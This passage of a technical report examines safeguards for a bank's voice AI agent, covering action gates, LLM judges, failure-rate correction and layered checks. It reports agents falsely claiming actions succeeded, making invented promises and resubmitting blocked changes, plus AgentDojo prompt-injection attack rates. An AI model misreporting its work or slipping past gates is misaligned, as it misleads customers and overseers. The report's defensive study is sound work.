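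The gates differed greatly in quality. The researchers compared each refusal with the correct sequence of actions for the task. The cancellation gate made 161 refusals, all of them correct. The baggage gate made 42, of which 40 blocked an action the agent should have taken. Code applies a rule the same way every time, so a badly written rule fails consistently. The researchers also tested the gates on the same tasks they had used to write them, so new tasks might reveal further errors.

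Gates add little when the tools already enforce the policy. On eight retail tasks with such tools, the success rate was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers attribute most of the drop to a programming error that blocked corrected requests the tools would have accepted.

A company with a long policy would need many gates. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes software that produces them from the written policy. A language model proposes rules, and ordinary code then repairs or rejects those that can't work. One proposal turned an instruction to authenticate the customer first into a ban on every tool until authentication. The ban included the tools that authenticate customers, so no conversation could have got past it. In a test without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

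A rule can also run without errors and still block the wrong actions. One policy required a phone company's agent to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The software instead banned the agent from requesting payment when a bill was overdue. Yu, Kim and Choi detected the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations.

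The finished gates cut the share of changes to customer records that broke a rule from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks. Much of the starting rate came from assuming that a customer must confirm each change separately. If one "yes" can cover several changes, the rate fell from 36.8% to 2.6% in airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% in retail. More than half of the remaining retail violations were of two rules that the software had never turned into gates.

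To find wrongful refusals, the researchers had another language model judge 109 tool calls that the gates would have refused in otherwise successful conversations. The model would have allowed 57 of them. Of those, 48 again depended on whether one "yes" was enough, and in six the model was wrong about the facts. In the other three, a gate mistakenly refused a cabin upgrade that the policy allows.

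The effect on task success was modest. Success rose from 39.2% to 47.6% in the airline tasks, which could be due to chance, although the improvement in repeated success was clearer. In the retail tasks, success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could also be due to chance.

FORGE can enforce rules that depend on a conversation's history. It records each message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that could have influenced it. Rules written in Datalog, a logic language, then determine whether the next action may run. The lost-card rule would deny a replacement unless the history contained a successful freeze of the card being replaced.

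Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE with three more capable models. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail. GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 percentage points in the airline tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.5. The median check took less than a millisecond, so a caller would not notice it.

FORGE guarantees that an action its rules forbid will not run, as long as every relevant action passes through the software and the facts it receives are accurate. LeanGuard and Soteria, two other gates, add machine-checked proofs.

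### Rules enforced by a second model

Many rules concern what people said. In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) count 29 of 43 requirements in the airline policy that depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. Suppose an agent sends the same booking request in two conversations, but the customer agreed in only one. A gate that examines only the request must treat both the same way, so it will be wrong in one of them.

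PolicyGuard gives the decision to a second language model. Before each tool call that would change a record, this model reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for that tool. It approves the call or blocks it, with a short message about what the agent should do next. For a lost card, the message might be "Offer to freeze the card and wait for the caller's answer." The second model could recognise an offer in any wording, which the lost-card gate can't do.

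With PolicyGuard, the share of airline tasks on which the agent succeeded in all four attempts rose from 46% to 58% for GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three agents succeeded every time on the 24 tasks that called for a refusal.

They also tested ToolGuard, which generates code guards from a policy. ToolGuard blocked 71% to 79% of attempted changes, compared with 37% to 58% for PolicyGuard, but many of the extra refusals were wrong. Claude succeeded in all four attempts on 50% of the tasks that required a change when it had no guard, 19% with ToolGuard and 58% with PolicyGuard. A simpler version of PolicyGuard approved none of the changes those tasks required when the researchers removed the conversation from its input.

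This doesn't show that a model is generally better than code, because ToolGuard may just have had poor rules. When Yu, Kim and Choi compared their own version of PolicyGuard with the NOMOS gates, they found no significant difference in task success. Conversations averaged 37.1 seconds with the model and 21.3 seconds with the gates. Each conversation contained about 1.4 checks, so if the checks account for the whole difference, each took roughly 11 seconds, which would be a long silence on a phone call. A NOMOS gate takes about three millionths of a second.

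False claims from customers can also cause errors in a second model. When customers in Kang and colleagues' tests claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, the share of tasks calling for a refusal that PolicyGuard handled correctly in all four attempts fell from 100% to 87.5%. PolicyGuard still helped, since the unguarded agent stayed at 75%. By contrast, such a claim can't change the `customer` value in the lost-card gate.

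The table compares the four systems on airline tasks. The agents and test settings differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Study | What applies the rules | Agent | Single-attempt success | Success on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Hand-written code | GPT-4o-mini | 29.6% → 42.0% | 8.0% → 26.0% (five attempts) |
| Yu, Kim and Choi | Code generated from the policy | Gemma 4 26B | 39.2% → 47.6% | 20.0% → 32.0% (five attempts) |
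| Palumbo and colleagues | Datalog rules | Average of three models | 74.7% → 81.5% | 58.0% → 67.3% (four attempts) |
| Kang and colleagues | Second language model | GPT-5.4 | 64.0% → 71.0% | 46.0% → 58.0% (four attempts) |

A bank can use both methods. Code suits conditions that can be checked in the bank's records, such as who owns a card and whether it is frozen. A second model suits conditions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the agent offered a freeze. If the code runs first, the caller waits for the model only when the request has passed all the code's checks.

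### When the gate receives a misheard fact

All four studies used typed conversations with simulated customers. On a phone call, the gate's rules stay the same, but some of the facts it uses come from speech recognition and may be wrong.

A misheard answer to an identity question usually causes a wrongful refusal, because the answer no longer matches the record. If the agent mishears at least one of the three answers in 30% of attempts, and errors are independent between attempts, 2.7% (0.3³) of genuine customers will fail three times and lose access. The errors probably aren't independent, since a recogniser that mishears an unusual surname may do so every time. Most of the customers locked out would then be those with particular names or accents.

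A misheard choice is more dangerous because the gate may approve it. The gate can confirm that a request is permitted, but not that the caller made it. Suppose a verified customer has cards ending in 4419 and 4490 and reports the first one lost, but the agent hears the second. Both cards belong to the customer, so the gate lets the agent freeze and then replace the wrong card.

Consent is also harder to verify on the phone. NOMOS accepts a confirmation only from the customer's own messages, which prevents the agent from inventing one. In a typed chat, those messages are exactly what the customer wrote, but on the phone a "yes" might come from a television or be meant for someone else in the room. A caller who interrupts may also say "yes" before hearing which card the agent is about to replace. With a speech-to-speech model, the gate would have to rely on a transcript that a different model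 produced.

The bank can reduce these errors by collecting critical facts through the phone's keypad or the bank's app instead of by voice. A card number entered on the keypad bypasses speech recognition, and it also bypasses the language model if the digits go straight to the gate. Before replacing a card, the bank could send a message to the customer's app with the card's last four digits and a button to approve the order. These steps take time and some callers can't use them, so the bank might reserve them for actions that are hard to reverse.

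### Why blocking is not enough

A gate can only accept or refuse the actions the agent proposes. If the agent never proposes the right one, the caller doesn't get what they need. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. Across the 26 tasks in which a gate intervened, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% with the gates, but about two-thirds of attempts still failed.

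Higher success rates can hide this problem, because an agent that changes nothing can still pass the tasks that call for a refusal. When Yu, Kim and Choi ran their gates with another model, Llama 3.3 70B, success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. But changes to customer records fell from 1.65 to 0.11 per conversation, so the agent may have improved mostly because it was unable to act.

PolicyGuard's results for GPT-5.4 show a similar pattern. The agent succeeded in all four attempts on 19.2% of the tasks where the customer had a valid request for a change, both with and without PolicyGuard. The whole gain came from tasks that called for a refusal.

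After a refusal, the agent may still promise the caller a new card, and the gate can't prevent this. PolicyGuard doesn't check spoken promises either, because it runs only when the agent tries to change a record.

A refusal message can help the agent recover by naming the missing step, as PolicyGuard's messages did. ToolGuard returned a fixed error, and agents often retried blindly. On tasks that required a change, conversations with GPT-5.4 grew by an average of 5.8 turns with ToolGuard and 3.8 with PolicyGuard, and either increase would make a phone call noticeably longer.

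### Guiding the whole workflow

*POLICYGUIDE*, by the same researchers (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), gives the agent its next step instead of waiting for it to attempt a forbidden action. A language model first turns the company's policy into a graph of steps and branches. For a lost card, the graph would run from the identity questions to the freeze offer, branch on the caller's answer, and continue to the replacement and the delivery estimate.

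During the conversation, a second model follows the graph. After each customer message, it finds the first incomplete step and instructs the agent to complete it. For example, if the caller gives a name but no address or phone number, the instruction would be to ask for one of those before going on. Ordinary code stores the position of each open request, so the system doesn't rely on a model to remember it.

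With GPT-5.4, PolicyGuide raised the average rate at which the agent succeeded in all four attempts at a task from 42% to 62% across airline, retail and phone-company tasks. Most of the gain came from the phone-company tasks, where the rate rose from 19% to 61%. Those tasks involve long sequences in which the agent diagnoses a fault, tells the customer what to try and checks the result. An action gate has few actions to check in such a conversation because the agent may not change any records. In retail, the rate rose by less than two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

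PolicyGuide also helped agents complete valid requests. Among airline tasks that required a change, the share that GPT-5.4 completed in all four attempts rose from 19.2% to 34.6%. Giving the agent the graph without the second model did not improve its results on these tasks, so the written procedure alone was not enough.

Kang and colleagues checked whether agents both followed the procedure and reached the right result. On the phone-company tasks, the agent did both in 56.2% of attempts with PolicyGuide, compared with 17.5% when it worked alone and 13.1% with PolicyGuard.

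PolicyGuide alone, however, cannot prevent unauthorised changes. It blocks the first one after a customer's message and sends the agent a correction, but an agent that immediately repeats the request will get it through, because blocking stops until the customer speaks again. In an audit of 18 failures, the second model had told the agent to transfer the customer too early in ten, and the agent had failed to make a necessary transfer in the other eight.

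The guide would also add a delay to every turn of a phone call, whereas PolicyGuard adds one only before the agent makes a change. A bank could use the guide to help the agent find the right steps and keep the lost-card gate as well. If the guide made a mistake, the gate would still protect other customers' accounts.

### Do tight limits send too many calls to people?

A company could object that an agent with tight limits will keep transferring callers to employees, which defeats the purpose of having it. Restrictions can certainly reduce the amount of work an agent completes. Palumbo and colleagues compared several on AgentDojo, a test in which agents do office and banking tasks while reading documents that may contain malicious instructions:

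| Restriction | Normal tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Only tools that a model selects for the task | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| Checks on who requested an action and where its target came from | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| No consequential action after reading untrusted content | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The strictest rule prevented only slightly more attacks than the checks on individual actions, but it nearly halved the number of completed tasks. The agents had no employees to transfer to, so the test doesn't measure transfers directly. In a call centre, many of the unfinished tasks would go to an employee.

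Yu, Kim and Choi found that their gates reduced normal task completion by 5 to 76 percentage points across different parts of AgentDojo. The reduction was largest where legitimate tasks resembled attacks. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. The gate blocked the payment because an attacker could have put a false number there. A bank would have to refer such payments to an employee or accept the risk.

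Lost-card calls are easier to restrict because the customer, the card and the usual address are all in the bank's records. The bank can require an employee's approval only for the unusual and risky part of the request, which is sending the card to a new address. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 lost-card calls, 4% of callers want the card sent to a new address, and each approval takes three minutes. Approvals would take employees 20 hours, compared with 500 hours if they had to approve every replacement.

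There is little evidence from real calls about the effect of restrictions. Checkers & Rally's, a US burger chain, uses voice AI to take 1.1 million drive-through orders a month. The number that need help from staff has halved since January, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). That figure doesn't isolate the effect of restrictions, and a mistake in a burger order does much less harm than a wrong change to a bank account.

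Limits can even reduce transfers to employees if they make a company willing to let the agent do more. A bank that relied only on instructions might send every lost-card call to an employee, because a mistake could affect any customer's account. With the gate in place, the bank could let the agent freeze a verified caller's card immediately, at any hour. Freezing the wrong card would inconvenience the customer, but an employee could unfreeze it.

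## Review after the call

Post-call review, the last of the four layers, takes three forms. People can listen to a sample of calls, LLM judges (language models asked whether a call met a criterion) can score every call, and software can compare what the agent said with the company's records.

Review can find errors that get past an action gate, such as a false promise or a freeze on the wrong one of a customer's two cards. A reviewer can take minutes, while a real-time check has milliseconds, and can use the whole call and later events. If the agent says it will freeze a card but never makes the tool call, only the rest of the call shows that the promise was false. If a customer disputes a payment on a card the agent said it had frozen, the call probably failed, even if it seemed to go well.

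If an agent makes an error during a call, a fast review afterward can limit the damage. Twilio, which sells phone software, runs its automated reviews as soon as the transcript is final, normally when the call ends, according to Twilio's *conversation relay integration*. Two new reviews, which detect hallucinations and score task completion, entered public beta on 17 November, according to Agile Brand Guide's *Twilio Adds Hallucination Detection and Task Completion Scoring for AI Agents* (2026). If a bank discovers within minutes that its agent wrongly told a customer their card was frozen, it may be able to freeze the card before a thief uses it, but it can't take back an address that the agent has read out to an impostor.

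### How many calls people need to review

Suppose a voice agent handles 10,000 lost-card calls a month and one in 1,000 fails seriously, making ten failures. If reviewers score 200 of the calls at random, each failure has a 2% chance of being sampled. The chance that none of the ten is sampled is about 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, so the reviewers have only about an 18% chance of seeing any failure.

If reviewers check 200 calls and find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. For an agent that handles 10,000 calls a month, that would be 150 failures a month.

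People would have to review about 2,600 calls for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten failures. Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* that a trained rater needs six to eight minutes to score the sound and delivery of a five-minute call. Tracing errors takes longer. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) report in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* that annotators spent 24 to 36 minutes per case when they marked every speech recognition error and counted the turns the agent needed to recover. At these speeds, reviewing 2,600 calls would take between 260 and 1,560 hours.

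Reviewers also overlook failures. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two annotators label the same 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine. Seven of their eight disagreements were over real defects that one annotator had missed. If the bank's reviewers notice 60% of the failures they hear, their chance of finding any in a sample of 200 calls falls from 18% to about 11%.

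A bank can find more failures by reviewing suspicious calls, such as those with a tool error or a caller who rang back about the same card. Suppose 1,000 calls meet these conditions and include eight of the ten failures. A random 200 of those calls would contain at least one failure 83% of the time. But this sample would greatly overstate the overall failure rate, so the bank still needs a random sample of all calls to estimate that rate.

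### Which defects LLM judges miss

LLM judges can score every call instead of a sample, but they miss many failures. Zhang and colleagues tested an agent that takes written orders for a Singapore coffee brand and has a built-in LLM judge. They generated conversations with five to nine customer messages each, reviewed them in full along with the tool calls, and compared their findings with the system's automatic verdicts. In one batch, human review found nine recurring problems, and the system caught two. In another batch of 100 conversations, human review found 23 defects, but the system passed every conversation.

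Most of the missed defects involved several turns. For example, the agent placed an order without a clear confirmation, listed items the customer had never added, or lost track of what "confirm my order" referred to after a few unrelated questions. The system was better at catching errors visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language.

The judge had described many of the missed defects, but the company had given it no suitable category for reporting them. It scored only customer intent, brand voice and personalisation, and half of the 30 recurring problems that people eventually found fit none of these. Across 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs. Of these, 114 described a problem with confirmation or the cart, and the judge filed 113 of those under brand voice. Its scores also had no effect on the final verdict, because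 a conversation failed only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule in the code.

Treating every note as a failure would probably have caused many false alarms, because the judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations, while the two annotators found defects in 19% and 11% of their sample. The researchers deliberately generated difficult conversations, so the low detection rate may not carry over to a bank's live calls. But the bank can avoid the same design mistakes by giving its judge a separate criterion for each assertion, such as the freeze offer, and failing any call that does not meet every criterion.

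A judge also needs the right evidence. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, created 400 customer-support cases with known answers, of which 100 were correct and 300 contained one planted fault each. Four of the six types of fault, including a refund without the required eligibility check, left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that read only the request and the reply could not tell these cases from the matching correct ones, because the text was identical. It flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty cases, depending on the type of fault, and flagged the correct ones just as often.

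When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct cases. But it rarely caught an invented promise in the reply. It flagged one wording all eight times, but three other wordings only once in 42 cases combined. It passed one reply in which the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the case. "Your card is frozen" is the same kind of claim, so a bank can't assume a judge with the full trace will check it.

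The judge in these tests was a small model with 14 billion parameters, and a stronger one might do better. Real faults may be harder to catch than planted ones. When a language model ran the support desk, the step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 cases the agent ended too early, compared with 44 of 50 planted early endings.

There is some evidence that a larger judge would not help much. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six models, from 20 billion parameters up to frontier systems such as GPT-5.4, score the tool calls that agents proposed for 3,808 business tasks. They compared the scores with those of a program that had the correct answers. On the most ambiguous requests, when the judges had no reference answer, their agreement with the program was roughly 77% to 82%, whatever the size of the model. A judge whose scores were unrelated to the program's would average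 50%. Combining all six judges did no better than using the best one, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

A reference answer does not always help either. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the program slightly less often when given one, apparently because they penalised agents for making the right tool calls in a different but valid order. A bank might therefore do better to give the judge the conditions a call must meet, rather than an example call to compare it with.

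Judges can also be too strict. Singh and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as judges with human annotators on 242 voice-agent conversations for a shop and a phone company. On the phone-company calls, the humans scored the agents 0.99 out of 1 for getting confirmation before irreversible actions, while both judges gave them about 0.2. They call the humans stricter, but they define a high score as meaning that the agent asked for confirmation, so the judges reported more violations. One likely reason is that the judges sometimes penalised an agent for transferring a risky request to a person, even when that was the safe choice.

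### Why agreement with people is not enough

Developers often validate a judge by measuring its agreement with human raters. This agreement can be good, as in EVA-Bench, where kappa was between 0.78 and 0.85. But a judge can agree with people on nearly every call and still miss most of the failures. If 10 of 1,000 calls fail, a judge that passes every call misses all 10 failures but still agrees with a perfect reviewer on 99% of calls.

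Kappa corrects for this. The judge that passes everything would have a kappa of 0, and one that caught two of the ten failures without any false alarms would have a kappa of only 0.33, despite agreeing with people on 99.2% of calls. A high kappa is better evidence than a high percentage, but it applies only to the criteria the researchers chose and the defects in their sample. The coffee company's judge could have agreed perfectly with people about brand voice while the system passed every unconfirmed order.

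Sayyad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash and three human raters score 209 recordings of a customer-support voice agent, including 57 with planted defects. On a five-point scale for audio clarity, the model scored 89% of recordings within one point of the human average. But when the researchers distorted eight recordings by cutting off the peaks of the sound wave, the humans lowered their clarity scores for all eight, while the model didn't lower its score for any. The overall agreement was high largely because most recordings sounded good.

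To measure how well an LLM judge finds failures, a bank needs to know the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of failed calls the judge flags, or 1 minus the miss rate. Specificity is the share of good calls it passes, or 1 minus the false alarm rate.

### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

With these two figures, the bank can estimate the true failure rate from the share of calls the judge flags. Let *p* be the true failure rate and *q* the share of calls flagged. The flagged calls consist of real failures and false alarms:

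*q* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 1.4% of 10,000 calls. The corrected failure rate is 0.004 / 0.19, or about 2.1%:

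| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed calls | 42 | 168 | 210 |
| Good calls | 98 | 9,692 | 9,790 |
| Total | 140 | 9,860 | 10,000 |

The judge misses 168 of the 210 failures, and 70% of its flags are false. It is still useful for choosing which calls people should review, because they would find 42 failures among the 140 flagged calls, compared with about three in a random sample of the same size. The correction estimates only the number of failures, so it can't help reviewers find the 168 that the judge missed.

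The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 0.995 instead of 0.99, the same 1.4% of flagged calls would imply a failure rate of 4.6%. If it were 0.986, false alarms would account for every flag, and the estimated failure rate would be zero.

To measure sensitivity and specificity, people must label a set of calls that the judge has also scored. Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that allows for the limited size of this set. If the set contained 1,000 good calls and 100 failed ones, the 95% interval in the example would run from zero to just over 5%. More than four-fifths of the variance would come from the specificity, so labelling more good calls would help the bank most.

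Failed calls are harder to collect when failures are rare, so a bank could plant faults in good calls, as Mohammadi did. But if the judge detects planted faults more easily than real ones, the bank will overestimate the judge's sensitivity and underestimate the failure rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when a judge is little better than guessing, because the denominator is then close to zero. The correction also fails when the judge flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues' system reported no failures in the batch where people found 23 defects, and no formula could have recovered the true rate from a count of zero.

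### Comparing the call with company records

A model can pick a claim such as "your card is frozen" out of the transcript, and a program can then check whether a freeze had succeeded by that point in the call, so the bank doesn't need a model to judge whether the claim is true.

*Inquesto Score* (2026), a scoring method for voice agents, combines a judge and the trace in a similar way. It records a "promised, not done" failure when the judge marks the call as a success but the agent never made the required tool call. It rates this failure as more serious than refusing service to a genuine customer.

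Reviewing only the conversation or only the tool calls would miss many failures. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested six agents on 555 customer-management tasks. In 23 to 40 tasks per agent, the reply passed but the agent had left out a required tool call or made it too few times. In another 11 to 25 tasks per agent, the only failure was in what the agent told the customer.

Even a strong model can't tell from a reply alone whether the agent did the work behind it. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes an agent that wrongly reported that a document did not exist. Two frontier models scored the answer 0.85 and 0.9 out of 1 without seeing the trace, which showed that the agent had never opened the document. They might have caught the error if they had seen the trace.

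A tool call in the trace doesn't prove the outcome either. Xu and colleagues distinguish between producing a tool call, sending it and establishing what happened afterwards. The trace may show that the agent ordered a replacement card, but the bank has to check its later records to learn whether the card was posted.

When the program checks these later records, it needs the card's history, including the time of each change, not just its current status. If a customer unfreezes the card in the bank's app an hour after the call, that evening's records will show an active card, and the program could wrongly report that the agent never froze it.

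Records don't show leaks, and they may not show that the agent misheard the caller. If the caller says "four four nine zero" and the recogniser writes 4419, the transcript, the tool call and the bank's records will all show the wrong card, and only the recording will have the number the caller gave.

### Transcripts and recordings

Speech recognition is least accurate on names and codes, as Singh and colleagues also found, and these are the details a bank most needs to check. A judge that reads only the transcript can't detect a wrong number if it looks plausible.

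In November 2026 Microsoft introduced four evaluators that use the recording to score task completion, customer satisfaction, coherence and groundedness. Microsoft's *Audio Evaluation for Voice Agents* describes a test on more than 1,000 calls from τ-Voice with known outcomes. Given the recording and the tool calls, the task-completion evaluator judged 79.8% of calls correctly. Adding a transcript barely changed its accuracy, which was 79.5%. Microsoft did not test the same evaluator without the recording, so these figures don't show whether audio improves its accuracy. Microsoft also left out calls whose outcome the evaluator could not have determined from the evidence, which may have made the task easier.

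At this accuracy, finding rare failures requires a great deal of human review. If the evaluator correctly judges 80% of failed calls and 80% of good ones, then in 10,000 calls with ten failures it will flag eight of the failures and about 2,000 good calls. When Microsoft ran the evaluator twice on the same calls with the same settings, 8.1% of the verdicts changed.

A recording may be more useful for narrow questions, such as whether the agent's voice read a confirmation code correctly. Checking this with a second speech recogniser would slow down a live call, but it can be done afterwards without delaying the caller. To catch the distortion that Gemini missed, Sayyad and colleagues suggest a simple program that detects it in the audio signal and sends the recording to a person.

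### Customer ratings

Customer ratings are easy to collect, but they are weak evidence that a call succeeded, as is the simulated callers' satisfaction in VAmoS Energy. A customer who is told that a card is frozen may give the agent five stars and learn a week later that it wasn't. An impostor who has just obtained someone's address would also be satisfied. Customers who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

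A model can estimate satisfaction for every call, but its scores may not match what customers think. Microsoft's audio and text evaluators, which used different models, gave the same rating out of five on 37.4% of calls and were within one point of each other on 84.0%. The test had no human ratings to compare with either evaluator's.

Low ratings can help a bank choose which calls to review, but later events are a better measure of success. For example, the bank can track whether the customer called again about the same card, or whether someone used the old card after the agent promised to freeze it.

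### Detecting gradual change

An agent's failure rate can rise gradually, for example as customers start calling about new products, or change suddenly when a vendor updates a model. Reviewers who check only a small sample of calls are slow to notice either change.

Suppose the failure rate rises from 2% to 3%. A weekly sample of 200 calls would contain about four failures before the rise and six after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewers would need to check about 3,800 calls from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. At 200 calls a week, each set would take 19 weeks.

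A judge that scores every call provides far more data, but changes in the judge can be mistaken for changes in the agent. With the sensitivity and specificity from the earlier example, a rise in the agent's failure rate from 2% to 3% would increase the share of flagged calls from 1.38% to 1.57%. If the agent stayed the same and the judge's false alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.2%, the share of flagged calls would increase by about the same amount.

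A judge's scores can change when its model or the software running it is updated. Mohammadi ran the same reply-only judge in August and again in October, with a newer version of the software that runs the model. The number of correct cases it flagged fell from 33 of 100 to 23. Sayyad and colleagues found a larger shift when they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new model scored audio clarity 1.5 points out of five below the human average, although it ranked recordings about as well as the old one. A bank that tracked only the average score might have concluded that its phone lines had deteriorated.

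To tell these changes apart, a bank can have the judge rescore a fixed set of calls that people have labelled after every update. Any change in those scores comes from the judge.

Replacing the agent's model can also make an unchanged monitor unreliable. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports on a failure detector calibrated on agents using one model and then applied to agents using another. It did little better than guessing and raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the new model, it scored 0.885 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A bank that changes its agent's model therefore needs labelled calls from the new agent as well as the old fixed set.

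Overall averages can hide problems too. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) recommends tracking how much an agent's results vary within and between runs, as well as the average. At the bank, the overall failure rate could stay at 2% while failures doubled for callers with a particular accent, if failures fell for other callers. Separate figures for each group and assertion could reveal this, but each figure would be based on fewer calls, so changes would take longer to detect.

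### The privacy cost of recording calls

Keeping recordings for review creates a privacy risk. A recording of a lost-card call contains the customer's voice, name, address and part of a card number. If the bank uses a judge on another company's servers, that company receives the data too.

Vendors offer some tools for compliance. Twilio's *Conversational Intelligence* mentions a ready-made check for call recording disclosures. Smart Customer Service's *Twilio Launches Conversation Memory, Conversation Orchestrator, Conversation Intelligence, and Agent Connect* reports that Twilio now supports voice workflows that comply with payment-card security standards.

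Removing personal details from a recording protects the customer but can destroy the evidence a reviewer needs. If software silences the card digits, nobody can check later whether the agent misheard them. If a bank deletes recordings after a week, it will have no recording to check when a customer disputes a payment a month later.

The bank can reduce this conflict by having software compare the spoken digits with the tool call soon after the call ends, save the result, and remove the digits from the recording. It could also keep recordings of flagged calls and a small random sample for longer, and delete the rest early. But the bank would then lose the recordings of most failures that the judge missed, including some that a customer's later complaint would have revealed.

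## What the four layers catch together and what they all miss

A bank that runs all four layers needs to know which failures they would all miss. The table covers the four failures in the lost-card call. "Prevents" means that a layer stops the failure from happening, "interrupts" means that it cuts the failure short, and "detects" means that it finds the failure afterwards, in a test or on a real call.

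| Failure | Simulated calls | Real-time check | Action gate | Post-call review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong card | Detect it, because testers know which card the caller lost | Can't see it if the agent's words match the transcript | Prevents changes to other customers' cards, but can't see a mix-up between the caller's own | Detects it from the recording, but not from a faulty transcript |
| Data disclosed before verification | Detect it | Interrupts it if the check has the verification status, though the caller may hear the first words | Prevents most leaks if the bank withholds the record until verification succeeds | Detects it, too late to take it back |
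| False claim of success | Detect it if an assertion compares the claim with the tool calls | Interrupts it if the check has the tool results | Can't see it | Detects it by comparing the claim with the trace |
| Skipped freeze offer | Detect it | Can't see it in a single reply, because no word in the reply breaks a rule | Code can require a freeze before a replacement, but only a gate that reads the conversation can require an offer | Detects it, but may need the recording if the caller interrupted |

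At least two layers can catch each failure, but many of the entries depend on the data the bank supplies. Protection is weakest against a mix-up between two cards that belong to the same caller. Once the agent is live, only human or automated review of the recording can find this error. Simulated calls can reveal the weakness before launch, but only if a tester gave the simulated customer two similar card numbers.

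### When miss rates multiply

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the usual case for layering with the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up. Several safeguards that each fail 1% of the time can together reduce the risk to one in ten billion, provided they fail independently.

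The independence condition is easy to overlook. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says in a chapter on defence in depth that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Two checks are independent if the failures one misses are no harder than average for the other to catch. If the same failures are hard for both, the second check adds less than its own miss rate suggests.

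Suppose the bank has three checks that miss 30%, 20% and 40% of failures. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024 of failures, or 24 in every 1,000.

Now suppose that 10% of failures are invisible to all three checks, while each check's overall miss rate stays the same. Of 1,000 failures, 100 are invisible and 900 are visible. The first check misses 300 in total, so it must miss 200 of the 900 visible ones, or 22.2%. By the same reasoning, the second misses 11.1% of the visible failures and the third 33.3%. If the checks are independent on the visible failures, the numbers that remain after each check are:

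| | Independent | 10% invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After the first check | 300 | 300 |
| After the second check | 60 | 122 |
| After the third check | 24 | 107 |

In general, if a share *b* of failures is invisible to every check and check *i* misses a share *mᵢ* overall, the share that escapes all of them is

*b* + (1 − *b*) × the product of (*mᵢ* − *b*) / (1 − *b*) over all the checks.

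Here visible failures account for only 7 of the 107, so improving how well the existing checks catch them would barely help. Adding a fourth check that misses 30% of failures, including all the invisible ones, would reduce the total from 107 to 102. Adding one that catches half of the invisible failures and nothing else would reduce the total to 57, although on its own it would miss 95% of failures and look almost useless.

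The three miss rates alone aren't enough for the bank to work out how many failures escape all three checks. The number could be anywhere from zero, if every failure is caught by at least one check, to 200, if the other two checks also miss everything the best one misses.

Even measuring the checks in pairs doesn't show how many failures all of them miss, as Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* Suppose there are four failures and three checks. In one case, all three checks miss the first failure, and each check also misses a different one of the other three. In a second case, no check misses the first failure, and each pair of checks misses a different one of the other three. In both cases, each check misses two failures and each pair jointly misses one, but only in the first case does a failure escape all three checks.

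The direct way to measure the combined miss rate is to run every check on the same set of known failures and count the ones that every check misses. If at least one check catches each of 300 failures, the true miss rate is probably below 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This estimate applies only to failures like those in the set, which can't include kinds of failure that nobody has found yet.

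### One transcript and one policy

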